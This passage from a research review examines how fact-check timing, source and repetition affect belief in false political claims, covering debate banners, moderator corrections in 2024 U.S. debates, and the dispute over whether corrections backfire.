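The immediate group knew before reading the post that it contained errors, and could see which sentences were wrong. Television viewers hear the claim first and get the verdict afterwards, even from a fast system. Participants also had to stay on the corrected page for at least two minutes and spent three minutes there on average, whereas Squash's summaries disappeared after 15 seconds. An annotated transcript on a web page would be closer to the experiment's conditions than a banner on a broadcast.

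The delayed correction was still fast by journalistic standards. It came a few minutes after the falsehood, about when a team of human fact-checkers might post a verdict during a debate. There, the politician's next few sentences would take the place of the experiment's distractor. If the result carries over to live speech, a service that takes three minutes might work at least as well on hostile viewers as one that takes three seconds, though it would work less well on everyone else.

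The distractor, a picture task, is also a weakness in the design because only the delayed-correction group did it. It might have tired people, or those who did well at it might have felt more confident and so more open to correction. Garrett and Weeks found almost no relation between success at the task and accuracy, which makes the second possibility less likely. They also point out that if the task did tire people, delayed correction would have looked better without it. That would shrink the average advantage of immediate correction, the finding designers of live systems would most like to rely on.

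The experiment tested one correction on one topic and measured beliefs in the same session. It also attributed the correction to a human organisation. If trust made the difference, corrections from software with no partisan reputation could be more or less effective. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication, with or without an automated source.

### Before, during or just after the claim

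The best later evidence on timing suggests that a correction should come just after a claim. For *Timing matters when correcting fake news* (2021), Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues showed 18 true and 18 false headlines to 2,683 people across two experiments. One group saw a "true" or "false" tag immediately before each headline, another saw it alongside the headline, and a third saw it immediately after rating the headline. A control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the headlines again without tags.

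Tags shown afterwards reduced the number of misjudged headlines by 25.3%, compared with 8.6% for tags shown alongside. Tags shown beforehand had little effect, with errors rising by 6.6% in one experiment and falling by 5.7% in the other. Brashier and colleagues think a tag works as feedback when it follows a judgment. Someone who has just judged a headline accurate is surprised to learn that it isn't, and people remember surprising feedback better.

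At first sight this contradicts the 2013 experiment, in which a correction beside the claim beat a later one. Several differences could account for it:

- Garrett and Weeks measured beliefs within minutes, while Brashier and colleagues waited a week, by which time memory matters more.
- "After" meant the next screen in one study and a three-minute wait in the other.
- The tags had one word each, so readers couldn't spend time weighing two long texts against each other.
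- Most of the advantage of the later tags came from true headlines, and Garrett and Weeks corrected only false claims. For false headlines alone, tags shown after and alongside did not differ significantly.

The last point removes much of the conflict between the studies, since neither found that people were worse, on average, at rejecting falsehoods when the correction appeared beside the claim.

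The two studies also differ on partisanship. In the 2013 study, attitudes mattered most when the correction was immediate. In the headline experiments, tags shown after the headline may have worked less well when the headline suited the reader's politics, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.025 in one version of the analysis and 0.129 in another). Even for those headlines, tags shown afterwards worked better than tags shown at the other two times. So the 2013 result does not establish a general rule that faster corrections divide people more.

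A verdict that appears a few seconds after a politician's sentence most resembles the tag shown after a headline, except that people watching a debate don't rate each sentence before seeing the verdict. Brashier and colleagues note that someone scrolling without much thought forms a weaker first impression, so feedback has less to correct. The same probably applies to a viewer who is half listening.

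The amount of detail in a correction may matter too. *The Landscape of User-centered Misinformation Interventions* (2023), a review, describes a study by Schaewitz and Krämer of corrections presented alongside false information. Detailed corrections helped readers remember the facts better than simple ones did, but also seemed to raise their concerns about the topic. Garrett and Weeks put a detailed correction beside a frightening story about privacy, so the detail could also have raised concerns among participants who opposed electronic health records.

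Even a two-day delay seems to matter little. Rich and Zaragoza (2020), in *Correcting Misinformation in News Stories*, corrected mistaken details in news reports either minutes or two days later, and found no evidence that the timing made a difference. Jia (2024), in *The effect of correction timing on the continued influence effect of misinformation*, found that corrections after a week were less effective on some measures than those made at once or after a day. But Jia tested only 86 students, split into three groups, and had no group without a correction. Both studies used invented or non-political stories, which give readers less reason to defend the falsehood.

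### Warning people in advance

Some false claims are predictable enough to correct before a politician makes them. Full Fact already writes verdicts on expected claims before a debate and could publish them beforehand. Researchers call correcting a claim in advance "prebunking" and correcting it afterwards "debunking".

Most direct comparisons find that later corrections work better. Dai, Yu and Shen (2021), in *The Effects of Message Order and Debiasing Information in Misinformation Correction*, wrote a story about a car accident with two accounts of its cause, one of them labelled as false. Corrections worked better when they came after the false account, and the advantage was still there a week later. They suggest that readers have to recall the false account to make sense of a later correction, which links the two in memory. Readers who see the correction first may not recall it when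 they reach the false account. *Investigating the role of source and source trust in prebunks and debunks* reports a smaller advantage for later correction among 5,228 people in Germany, Greece, Ireland and Poland, on climate change and COVID-19. Naming the European Commission as the source made debunking less effective for people with little trust in the European Union, much as distrust weakened the FactCheck.org article.

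The most useful of these studies for political claims is a Slovak one, which Priesol, Jalakšová and colleagues summarise in a 2026 commentary for the country's Institute for Financial Policy. In the first of two experiments, on the war in Ukraine, people who saw a correction after rating a false claim trusted the claim up to 6.1 percentage points less two weeks later. A correction shown before the claim had no effect if people first saw the claim two weeks later. But if they rated the claim right after reading the correction, their trust in it was still 4.5 points lower at the end. Advance correction may therefore work if the gap is short, so a fact-check published an hour before a debate might do more than one published two weeks before.

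The second experiment added claims about politics, climate and health. Debunking reduced trust in false political claims, but the effect was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics and attitudes. Only the effect on health claims remained significant, at 8.3 points. Trust in the false health claims was higher to begin with, which left more room for it to fall.

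Debunking, unlike advance correction, also made people more sceptical of true statements. Prague University of Economics and Business' *What Really Works Against Disinformation?*, which covers four experiments by the same team with more than 3,000 people, reports the same effect and no sign of backfire. Brashier and colleagues found that belief in true headlines rose instead, probably because they tagged those headlines as true, while the Slovak team corrected falsehoods and left true statements alone. A live service that shows only its "false" verdicts resembles the Slovak design and could make viewers doubt accurate statements as well.

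Election research has found better results for advance information. In *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*, Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of countering claims of voter fraud. One was a set of articles in which Republican judges and officials rejected Trump's claims about the 2020 election. The other explained how officials would keep the 2022 election secure and warned that people might hear false claims about it. The share of participants who accepted Joe Biden as the rightful winner in 2020 rose from 71.8% to 76.1% with the Republican sources and to 75.4% with the advance information. Among Republicans, it rose from 32.5% to 43.8% and 38.5% respectively, so neither approach backfired on average in the group most likely to believe the false claim.

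In a parallel experiment in Brazil after the 2022 presidential election, the advance information did better than statements by allies of the losing president, Jair Bolsonaro, on four of six measures of confidence and belief in fraud.

This doesn't really contradict the studies that favour debunking, because the two messages had different sources and facts as well as different timing. The advance information also wasn't strictly in advance, because Trump had been making claims of fraud for two years and most participants must have heard them already.

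A third experiment, also in the United States, tested the facts with and without the warning. The information about election security increased confidence and reduced belief in fraud on five of six measures when it came without a warning, and on none when it came with one. The two versions differed significantly from each other on only one measure, so the warning may simply have added nothing. Among Republicans, though, it seems to have made the information somewhat less effective. Their belief in false statements about elections fell from 41.3% to 19.7% without the warning but only to 24.4% with it. Carey and colleagues suspect that the warning reminded Republicans of fact-checkers, whom most Republicans regard as biased. A broadcaster that opens a debate by telling viewers to expect falsehoods might run into the same problem.

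### How long corrections last

A debate may take place weeks before the vote, and most of a correction's effect seems to disappear by then. Porter, Thorson, Wood and their co-authors ran eight experiments with 17,629 people in the last two months of the 2020 American election campaign, and questioned the same people again later. Their article put the remaining effect at 66% after one week and 50% after more than two. The later *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* lowers these figures to 48.9% and 34.3%, and the second is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Of the six claims followed for more than two weeks, only one, about Trump's reaction to the separation of migrant children from their families, still showed a clear effect, which had hardly faded.

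Chae, Groeling and Song's *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026), a study of 6,983 people, also found that the effects of fact-checks largely faded within two weeks. In its second experiment, people saw fact-checks of two claims from American politics, that Trump planned to cut Medicare and that Kamala Harris wanted to defund the police. Some later received simple reminders to think about whether the claims were accurate, without seeing the full fact-check again. The effect normally weakened after five to seven days, but with reminders it could last up to two weeks, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Extend the power of a fact-check with accuracy prompts*.

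In Rich and Zaragoza's three experiments, belief in the mistaken information rose again within two days even though participants still remembered the correction, so forgetting is only part of the problem. A viewer might remember that a fact-checker disputed the crime figures and still feel, a few days later, that crime is probably up.

Hearing the falsehood again makes this worse. Craig and Vijaykumar (2023), in *One Dose Is Not Enough*, found that the benefit of the World Health Organization's COVID-19 corrections shrank when misinformation followed them in the same session. Candidates often repeat a disputed claim later in the same debate, after the banner correcting it has gone. Software could recognise the repetition and show the verdict again.

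## Fact-checks of campaign debates and speeches: beliefs and votes

In most experiments on real campaign speech, fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, even when the politician was from their own side. The results for votes are mixed. Verdicts shown during a 2013 governor's debate changed how people said they would vote, but corrections of Donald Trump in 2016 had no detectable effect on his support. Most later studies have had results similar to the Trump one.

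### A banner under the New Jersey governor's debate

In an experiment reported in *Real-time fact-checking can change people's opinion about a candidate*, Wintersieck (2017) showed 321 people an edited recording of one of the debates in New Jersey's 2013 race for governor. Chris Christie, the Republican incumbent, was running against Barbara Buono, a Democratic state senator. The recording included both candidates' opening and closing statements and three of the issues they discussed.

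Nine groups saw a fact-check in a banner at the bottom of the screen, and a tenth watched without one. Each of the nine saw a different combination of verdict and source. The verdict confirmed what a candidate had said, contradicted it or was mixed, such as "half true", and the source named was PolitiFact, Fox or MSNBC.

When the banner confirmed a candidate's statements, people rated the candidate's performance more highly and were more likely to say the candidate had won. Contradicting the statements had the opposite effect on both judgments. Vote intentions also changed.

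| Verdict in the banner | Intention | Strong Democrats | Independents | Strong Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat honest | Vote for the Democrat | 47% more likely | 54% more likely | 16% more likely |
| Republican mostly false | Vote for the Republican | 40% less likely | 40% less likely | 12% less likely |
| Democrat mostly false | Vote for the Republican | 20% more likely | 7% more likely | No figure given |

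These percentages are probably relative, which would make the effects smaller than they look. If a strong Democrat had a 10% chance of voting for Christie and became 40% less likely to do so, the chance would fall to 6%.

The groups were also very small, with about 32 people in each of the ten and fewer once the analysis divides them by party. If a third of the participants were independents, only about 11 independents watched without a banner, and one of them answering differently would change that group's result by nine percentage points. One row of the table looks like noise. A bad verdict on the Democrat moved her party's strongest supporters towards Christie more than it moved independents, which is the opposite of what most people would expect.

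Small groups make null results even harder to interpret. Wintersieck found that a half-true verdict had the same effect as no fact-check, and questioned whether such ratings are useful. But an experiment comparing two groups of 32 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.7 standard deviations. Combining the three half-true groups lowers that threshold to just under 0.6. In the health-records experiment, immediate correction outperformed delayed correction by less than a quarter of a standard deviation, and the New Jersey study could easily have missed an effect of that size.

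The study also found no evidence that the source of the fact-check affected opinions of the candidates. This would be good news for broadcasters with a partisan reputation if it held within each party. But if the name Fox made a verdict more convincing to Republicans and less convincing to Democrats, the two effects could cancel out in the average. Detecting this would require comparing how each party reacted to the same verdict from different sources, and in this study those groups had perhaps a dozen people each.

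The participants watched a short recording at a researcher's request, so they may have paid more attention to the banner than people watching a debate at home would. Wintersieck's article also gives no figures for factual beliefs, so it is unclear whether viewers learned something about New Jersey from the banner or only got an impression of which candidate was honest.

### Trump's convention speech and first debate

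In *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation*, Coppock, Gross and colleagues (2022) present the New Jersey study as an exception to the usual finding that fact-checks barely change attitudes to politicians. For the usual finding they cite, among others, a study by Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood, who ran two experiments during the 2016 presidential campaign.

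The first was about crime. In his speech to the Republican convention in July, Trump described a country where violence was rising. On 30 September, the researchers surveyed 1,203 people through a polling company and 2,983 through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Each person read one of five articles:

- an article about birdwatching;
- a news article reporting Trump's claims;
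- the same article with a fact-check, which cited official figures showing that violent crime had fallen for decades and that the homicide rate in 2015 was half that of 1991;
- the article and fact-check, followed by a statement from Paul Manafort, Trump's campaign chairman at the time of the convention, rejecting the figures;
- all of this plus Manafort's suggestion that nobody should trust the FBI, because it had not recommended charging Hillary Clinton over her emails.

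Participants then rated the change in crime over the previous ten years on a five-point scale, with higher numbers meaning a greater increase. The published results for the polling company's sample imply these averages.

| Article | Clinton supporters | Trump supporters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birdwatching | 3.64 | 4.17 | 0.53 |
| Trump's claims | 3.30 | 4.17 | 0.87 |
| Claims and fact-check | 2.70 | 3.31 | 0.61 |
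| Claims, fact-check and denial | 2.90 | 3.62 | 0.72 |
| Claims, fact-check, denial and attack on the FBI | 2.52 | 3.65 | 1.13 |

The fact-check alone lowered Trump supporters' average belief that crime was rising by almost 0.9 points, at least as much as it lowered Clinton supporters', and narrowed the gap between them. Manafort's attack on the FBI weakened the correction among Trump supporters, but they still believed less strongly that crime was rising than the Trump supporters who had read only his claims. With the attack added, Clinton supporters' belief fell further than with the fact-check alone, so the gap grew to 1.13 points.

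This pattern is polarization without backfire, but the evidence for it is mixed. The gap after Manafort's statements differed significantly from the gap after the birdwatching article, but not from the gap after Trump's uncorrected claims. On Mechanical Turk, the gap was 0.97 with the claims alone, 0.92 with the fact-check, 1.19 with the denial and 1.10 with the attack on the FBI. In a real debate, a politician who notices a correction can attack the fact-checker a few seconds later, so the denial and attack conditions may be more realistic than the fact-check alone.

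The correction also made Trump supporters trust the article less. On Mechanical Turk, it lowered their rating of the article's accuracy by 0.21 points on a four-point scale and raised Clinton supporters' rating by 0.65. Ratings of the article's fairness changed in the same directions, as did both ratings in the other sample. Trump supporters accepted the crime figures, or at least changed their answers, but thought less of the article that supplied them. If every correction during a campaign did this, they might eventually stop paying attention. The experiment used only one article, so it can't show whether such reactions accumulate.

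Neither sample showed a significant change in how favourably people viewed Trump. The researchers worried that they had tested the claim too late, more than two months after the speech, when participants might already have seen a fact-check of it. They therefore ran their other experiment on the night of a debate.

Researchers asked 1,546 people on Mechanical Turk to watch the first debate between Trump and Clinton, and opened a survey as soon as it ended. Everyone read Trump's statement that thousands of jobs were leaving Michigan and Ohio. A random half also read a fact-check saying that unemployment had fallen in both states and that each had gained 70,000 jobs in the past year. The fact-check reduced belief that unemployment had risen, by 0.34 points on a five-point scale among Clinton supporters and 0.54 points among Trump supporters. The difference between these two effects was not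 statistically significant.

Viewers might conclude from Trump's remark that unemployment was rising. The fact-check corrected that conclusion, although he had not stated it. The New York Times noted that both states had lost many manufacturing jobs over the past generation, so software that checked only his words could reasonably have rated them partly true. That verdict would have done little to correct viewers' beliefs about unemployment.

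Five days later, the fact-check had not detectably changed participants' opinion of Trump or their intention to vote for him. But his supporters had become less likely to say he had won the debate. The estimated drop is 0.15, from about 0.69 to 0.54, on what appears to be a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers call this decline slight, but it is hardly trivial. Judgments of who won also changed in New Jersey, so the two studies' results may differ less than they first appear to. Viewers might think a candidate debated badly and still see no reason to change their vote.

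The result on votes is also less precise than it sounds. The estimate for Trump supporters was a loss of one percentage point, with a margin of error of about six points either way. The experiment rules out a mass loss of supporters, but not a loss of 3%, which would matter a great deal to a candidate in a close race.

### Why support moved in one study and not the other

Nyhan and his co-authors suggest that fact-checks have larger effects when voters know less about the candidates and have weaker party loyalties. By the autumn of 2016, nearly every American had an opinion of Trump, and one more false claim added little to it. A viewer who had never heard of Buono had much more to learn from a banner calling her honest. This can't be the whole explanation, because Christie was already nationally known and the banners about him seemed to change votes too.

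The corrections also differed in content. The New Jersey banners gave a verdict on what the candidate had said, while the Trump fact-checks gave a statistic, and readers had to work out what it implied about him. Someone can learn that crime has fallen without concluding that Trump is dishonest, especially if they think he was talking about their own city or about how safe people feel.

The New Jersey study also asked for vote intentions after showing only a short recording, which may have been most of what participants knew about the race. The debate-night experiment waited five days, during a campaign that gave participants many other things to think about. But delay doesn't explain the lack of change in opinions of Trump in the crime experiment, which measured them in the same survey as the fact-check.

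Sample size is the most worrying difference. With two groups of 32, an effect has to be about half a standard deviation to be statistically significant. If a banner's real effect were a tenth of a standard deviation, a significant result from groups this small would exaggerate it about fivefold. The direction of the New Jersey results may well be right, but there is little reason to trust their size.

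Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a large sample and little-known candidates. The question has more practical relevance now that services such as Verum Signal use software to check debates for offices like secretary of state, where many voters know almost nothing about the candidates.

### Single corrections and repeated ones

In the eight 2020 experiments by Coppock and colleagues described in the previous section, reading a fact-check immediately reduced false belief by an average of 10.5 points out of 100, though the effect weakened over the following weeks. Feelings towards the people and groups involved changed by less than half a point on a 100-point scale.

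This is strong evidence that correcting a belief needn't change an attitude, but the research mainly measured attitudes towards the targets of false stories. One story falsely alleged that the judge Amy Coney Barrett had made homophobic remarks, and the researchers asked what people thought of Barrett. Fact-checks that clear someone's name may affect attitudes differently from those that catch a candidate in a falsehood.

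Voters may also object to several false claims even if they would forgive one. Aird and colleagues tested this on 370 Australians, using real statements by Malcolm Turnbull and Bill Shorten, then the leaders of Australia's two main parties. Each participant saw statements by only one of them. Some read fact-checks of four false and four true statements, and others read fact-checks of four false statements and one true one. The fact-checks corrected beliefs about equally well on both sides of politics. Support for the politician, including vote intention, fell only when false statements outnumbered true ones by four to one.

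Swire-Thompson (2019), in *They Might Be a Liar But They're My Liar*, reports a similar pattern for American politicians of both parties. People thought less of them when the study corrected many more of their statements than it confirmed, but the effect was "extremely small".

Given these results, it matters which verdicts a live service displays. Suppose a candidate makes 40 checkable claims and 8 are false. Showing every verdict would present the candidate as right 80% of the time, while showing only the false ones would make the candidate look always wrong. The second approach would probably reduce the candidate's support more, and unfairly, because it misrepresents the candidate's record. The New Jersey results also suggest this, because favourable verdicts there raised a candidate's ratings.

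### Corrections that leave the candidate's argument intact

In France, accurate facts may have helped a candidate whose claims they contradicted. During the 2017 presidential campaign, Guriev, Zhuravskaya and colleagues tested how people responded to misleading claims about immigration made by Marine Le Pen, the far-right candidate (*Facts, Alternative Facts, and Fact Checking in Times of Post-Truth Politics*, 2017). They recruited 2,480 people in five regions where the far right was traditionally strong. One group read her claims, another read official figures on the same subjects, a third read both and a fourth read neither.

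The official figures made people's knowledge much more accurate, whether or not they also saw Le Pen's claims. But her claims raised the share who intended to vote for her by about 5 percentage points, and showing the figures alongside them did not reduce this increase.

Guriev and colleagues think salience, or how prominent an issue is in voters' minds, explains the result. Anything about immigration, true or false, reminds people of the issue on which Le Pen campaigned. Distrust can't be the reason, because participants believed the official sources far more than they believed Le Pen. The clearest support for salience comes from people who had overestimated unemployment among migrants. Their intention to vote for Le Pen rose by 8 points after they read her claims, 7 after they read the claims with the figures, and 5 after they read the figures alone, even though the figures showed that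 migrant unemployment was lower than they had thought.

The fact-check weakened part of her argument. The share of people who thought refugees came for economic reasons rose by 13 percentage points after her claims alone, and by 7 points when the official figures followed. Voters seem to have become somewhat less convinced by her reasoning but no less willing to vote for her.

A debate viewer hears the claim whether or not it is corrected, so the relevant comparison for live corrections is between participants who read only the claims and those who also read the figures. The fact-check improved the second group's knowledge but made no difference to how they intended to vote. The result does suggest a drawback to repeatedly checking a candidate's favourite topic, since each banner keeps viewers thinking about it. But the participants read text about a single issue and gave their voting intentions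 in the same survey, and Guriev and colleagues expect the effects to shrink with time.

### The 2017 British election

A correction can affect a vote only if voters still remember or believe it on polling day. *Correcting campaign misinformation* followed 1,841 people through the British general election of June 2017 to study the correction of a claim that migrants from the European Union had put the National Health Service under "unprecedented pressure" and forced doctors to take on 1.5 million extra patients in three years.

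The correction, adapted from a real Full Fact article, accepted that immigration cost money but compared the estimated extra cost, £160 million, with other pressures on the health service. New technology and better standards of care had cost ten times as much, and inflation and rising wages eighteen times as much. Three groups read the same text and graph, each attributed to a different source: an independent fact-checking organisation, the left-leaning Guardian or the right-leaning Daily Telegraph. A control group rated the claim again without reading the correction.

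Accuracy rose by 0.19 points on a five-point scale with the independent source, 0.28 with the Guardian and 0.30 with the Telegraph. The three effects did not differ significantly. At the second interview, an average of 16 days later, all three had practically disappeared.

About 90% of the first interviews took place by 28 May, at least eleven days before the vote on 8 June, and the second round began on 9 June. The study did not test whether the fact-check changed votes. But if most of its effect on belief had gone by 9 June, there can't have been much left the day before, so timing alone could prevent a fact-check from affecting votes. A correction during a debate just before an election would have a better chance of doing so.

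Nyhan and Reifler (2016), in *Estimating Fact-checking's Effects*, found more lasting effects from repeated exposure. During the 2014 American midterm campaign, their participants read nine PolitiFact articles in three sessions over about a month. When tested after the election, typically about two weeks after the last session, they knew substantially more about the issues than people who had read press releases. During the sessions, the researchers had also tested them on each article, giving them up to three attempts to answer correctly. Television viewers aren't tested this way, so the results are closer to the most that a correction service running throughout a campaign could achieve.

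The British study, with more than 400 people in a typical group, found no significant difference between sources on average. But people who had voted to leave the European Union resisted the correction when it came from the Guardian and accepted it from the Telegraph or the independent organisation. The New Jersey experiment may have missed a similar difference within its audience.

### When the moderator corrects the candidate

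The oldest way to correct a candidate live is to have a moderator do it. Boston University's *Moderators should point out factual errors in real time, Americans say* (2024) reports a poll taken shortly before the June 2024 debate between Joe Biden and Trump. More than two-thirds of respondents wanted moderators to point out inaccuracies during the debate, including 81% of Democrats and 67% of Republicans.

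CNN's moderators did not correct the candidates that night. When Trump debated Kamala Harris in September, ABC's moderators corrected him four times and never corrected her, according to ABC News' *As Trump and Harris spar, ABC's moderators grapple with conducting a debate* (2024). Conservatives called the corrections one-sided. CNN's choice had suited Trump but protected the channel from the same accusation, according to Axios' *Conservatives cry foul as ABC fact-checks debate* (2024).

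Polls after the debate found the audience divided over whether the moderators were fair. In YouGov's *Reactions to Harris-Trump Debate* (2024), 39% called them fair and unbiased. The Post Millennial, a conservative news site, reported in *41% of independents say ABC debate moderators were unfair to Trump* that 35% of all YouGov respondents thought Trump was treated unfairly. Among independents, 41% said this of Trump and 2% of Harris, while 46% thought both candidates were treated fairly.

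The polls can't establish that people stop supporting live corrections once they see some, because pollsters asked different people different questions, and viewers judged everything the moderators did. Some of what the moderators did favoured Trump. Poynter, a journalism institute, cites an MSNBC count in which he spoke for over five minutes longer than Harris, partly because the moderators let him talk out of turn.

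The polls are even less informative about votes. Langer Research (2024) analysed an ABC News/Ipsos survey in which 69% of Democrats and Democratic leaners said the debate had made them see Harris more favourably. Only 34% of Republicans and Republican leaners said the same of Trump. The share of his supporters who backed him strongly was 56%, compared with 60% before. The corrections may have contributed to these results, but so may anything else that happened in the debate. Comparing it with CNN's uncorrected debate wouldn't isolate the effect of the corrections, because Trump had a different opponent.

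No published experiment appears to have isolated the effect of a moderator's corrections. Researchers could do this fairly simply by editing the corrections out of a recorded debate, showing some people the full version and others the edited one, and asking both groups about the claims, the candidates and the moderators. A third group could see the same corrections in a banner, which would show whether viewers object to the correction itself or to a supposedly neutral host arguing with their candidate.

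Even a fair checker will often correct one candidate more than the other. ABC News reported that, for the June 2024 debate, the New York Times identified 20 false statements by Trump and none by Biden, while the Associated Press corrected 11 by Trump and four by Biden. A viewer who assumes that fairness means equal numbers would see bias in either list, and software that produced the same verdicts would face the same complaint.

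Moderators can also correct only a few claims without taking over the debate. In Poynter (2020), Kiely of FactCheck.org worried that viewers would assume any claim the moderator didn't correct was true. Kessler, then the Washington Post's fact-checker, thought it might be worth ending with a quick round on five campaign statements that fact-checkers had already rated false. The moderator could prepare these in advance and would not have to interrupt anyone. Kessler did not expect debate fact-checking to decide the election, because he thought Americans don't vote for whoever makes the most accurate statements.

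## The dispute over whether corrections backfire

Even a broadcaster who accepts that live corrections rarely change votes might worry that they will strengthen supporters' belief in a candidate's false claim. Much of this worry goes back to an experiment on 130 students. Researchers have since tested thousands of people on dozens of issues and have almost never found a group whose average belief in a false claim grew stronger after a correction. But some individuals' belief may have grown stronger even when the group's average did not, and few of these tests resembled a heated campaign debate.

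### The Iraqi weapons experiment

*When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) reports an experiment run in autumn 2005 on undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest. The students read a mock news article about a speech President George W. Bush gave during the 2004 campaign. The article quoted his real words about the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists, which could suggest that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction when the United States invaded in 2003. For a randomly chosen group, the article then described the Duelfer Report, an official American investigation that found no stockpiles of such weapons and no active programme to produce them.

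Everyone then used a five-point scale to rate their agreement with a statement that Iraq had had an active weapons programme and large stockpiles, but that Saddam had hidden or destroyed the weapons just before American forces arrived. Among the 33 conservatives, 32% of those who had read no correction agreed, compared with 64% of those who had read one. Among the other 97 students, 22% agreed without a correction and 13% with one.

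Nyhan and Reifler attribute the result to counterarguing. Conservatives may have come away from reading about the Duelfer Report with more arguments in mind that the weapons existed than they had before. Nyhan and Reifler doubted that distrust of the press could explain the result, because people who distrust an article should ignore it. Their reasoning isn't quite conclusive, since someone who thinks journalists are hostile to Bush might take a denial from them as a sign that he was right.

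The 32-point difference has a margin of error of about 33 points either way because the groups were so small. Four or five students answering differently would have erased it. Nyhan and Reifler did find a significant backfire among students to the right of centre when they modelled the whole sample and used all five points of the scale. The wording of the statement may have contributed, because it mentioned hidden weapons, which would explain why nobody had found any.

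In spring 2006 Nyhan and Reifler tried again with 197 students, a simpler article and a simpler question about the weapons. This time the correction made conservatives more accurate. Nyhan and Reifler suggest the result may have changed because the Bush administration had stopped relying on the weapons to justify the war, because conservatives now cared less about Iraq, or because the new wording left less room for argument. They then looked separately at the only eight conservatives who considered Iraq the country's most important problem. The correction appeared to make this group less accurate, but the effect was not statistically significant.

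The same students also read about two other issues. On one, Bush had said that his tax cuts helped increase government revenue, and the correction pointed out that revenue fell sharply after the 2001 cuts and was still below its 2000 level in 2004. Among 60 conservatives, 36% of those who didn't see the correction agreed with Bush's claim, compared with 67% of those who did. Bush was really claiming that revenue was higher than it would have been without the cuts, so a reader could reasonably have thought the correction irrelevant. This might explain why the correction failed to persuade conservatives, but not why those who read it were more likely to agree with Bush.

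The remaining correction addressed a claim by Democrats that Bush had banned stem cell research, when he had only limited federal funding for it. The correction worked on moderates and conservatives but had no significant effect on liberals. In all, two of the four experiments produced a backfire, both among conservatives.

### Larger tests

In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2016) applied Nyhan and Reifler's design to many more issues. In their first draft, they covered 36 issues and found a backfire on only one, again Iraqi weapons. That backfire disappeared when they asked about the weapons in simpler words, according to Poynter (2016). By the final version, they had tested 52 issues on more than 10,100 people and found no correction that backfired.

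According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly improved accuracy on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. Testing 52 issues in three groups makes 156 comparisons, so chance alone would have produced about four significant backfires if the corrections had no effect. Wood and Porter noticed that people were most willing to accept a correction when it contradicted the other side, which could polarize the parties.

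Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, tested for backfire on contentious subjects in three experiments. One, which began about ten days after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando, Florida, showed people evidence for or against gun control. The other two used videos about the minimum wage and summaries of research on the death penalty. Guess and Coppock estimated the effects separately for supporters and opponents of each policy, which gave 24 estimates. In 23 of these, people's answers moved in the direction of the evidence, and 11 of those shifts were statistically significant. The one exception was tiny. Most of the questions were about opinions, which people may defend more stubbornly than factual beliefs.

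| Study | Participants | Issues | Groups whose average belief or attitude backfired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and Reifler, 2005 | 130 | 1 | Conservatives (33 people) |
| Nyhan and Reifler, 2006 | 197 | 3 | Conservatives, on tax cuts (60 people) |
| Wood and Porter | Over 10,100 | 52 | None in the final version |
| Guess and Coppock | 3,977 | 3 | None |

The total for Guess and Coppock uses the participant counts in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, which left their conclusions unchanged.

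Another theory holds that corrections backfire by repeating the false claim, which makes it more familiar and so easier to believe. A live banner could have this effect on viewers who missed the claim when the politician made it. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* (Prike, Blackley and colleagues, 2023) tested corrections on people who had not seen the false claim beforehand. The corrections did not backfire, either immediately or after a week. Participants who had reason to be sceptical of the correction showed some sign of backfire, but only on one of two measures.

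Nyhan and Reifler no longer present backfire as a common result. They worked with Wood and Porter on the 2016 Trump experiments, in which corrections made his supporters' beliefs more accurate. *The Debunking Handbook 2020*, Skeptical Science's guide for people who correct misinformation, describes backfire as occasional and advises against withholding corrections for fear of it. Reifler, Wood and Porter are among its many co-authors. In *Uncertain podcast on backfire effect persistence*, Nyhan (2024) refers readers to his article on why backfire doesn't explain the persistence of false political beliefs. The article gives more weight to other causes: the effects of corrections fade, corrections often miss the people who need them, and political leaders keep promoting false claims.

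### What an average can hide

An experiment can only compare the average beliefs of people who saw a correction and people who didn't. It can't measure the correction's effect on any one person, because nobody can both see it and not see it. If a correction lowers average belief in a false claim by 10 points out of 100, it may have lowered everyone's belief by 10 points. Or it may have lowered belief by 15 points in 80% of people and raised it by 10 points in the other 20%, since 0.8 × (−15) + 0.2 × 10 is also −10.

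Guess and Coppock point out that average effects can show that backfire happens but can't rule it out. If a group's average belief moves away from the correction, the correction must have backfired for at least some members. It may also have backfired for some members of a group whose average moved toward the correction, no matter how many studies find that result.

They therefore also checked whether evidence made people's answers more spread out, as it should if some people move one way and some the other. The spread did not increase in the gun control experiment. In the minimum wage experiment, it was larger in one of the groups that saw a video from each side, but this could also happen if everyone moved the same way by different amounts.

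The check isn't very sensitive either. In the made-up example, suppose the ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points without a correction. If people's reactions don't depend on their starting beliefs, the mixture of reactions raises the standard deviation only to about 27. An experiment would need roughly 1,400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that increase, twice as many as in Guess and Coppock's largest experiment.

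Asking the same people before and after a correction does not fully solve the problem, because people's answers vary even when nothing has happened. Someone who rates a claim at 60 today might rate it at 55 or 66 next week. A person whose first answer was unusually low will probably give a higher one the second time, which statisticians call regression to the mean. If the person saw a correction in between, the rise looks like a backfire.

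Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, measured how often corrections backfire. In two experiments, 388 and 532 people rated 21 false claims from 0 to 10 and rated them again three weeks later. Only some saw a correction after their first rating. The researchers counted every rise of two points or more.

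In the first experiment, about 13% of ratings rose this much after a correction, compared with 24% without one. The second experiment had a very similar result, and none of the 21 claims had significantly more rises with a correction than without. An analyst who looked only at the corrected group would have concluded that corrections had backfired for one rating in eight.

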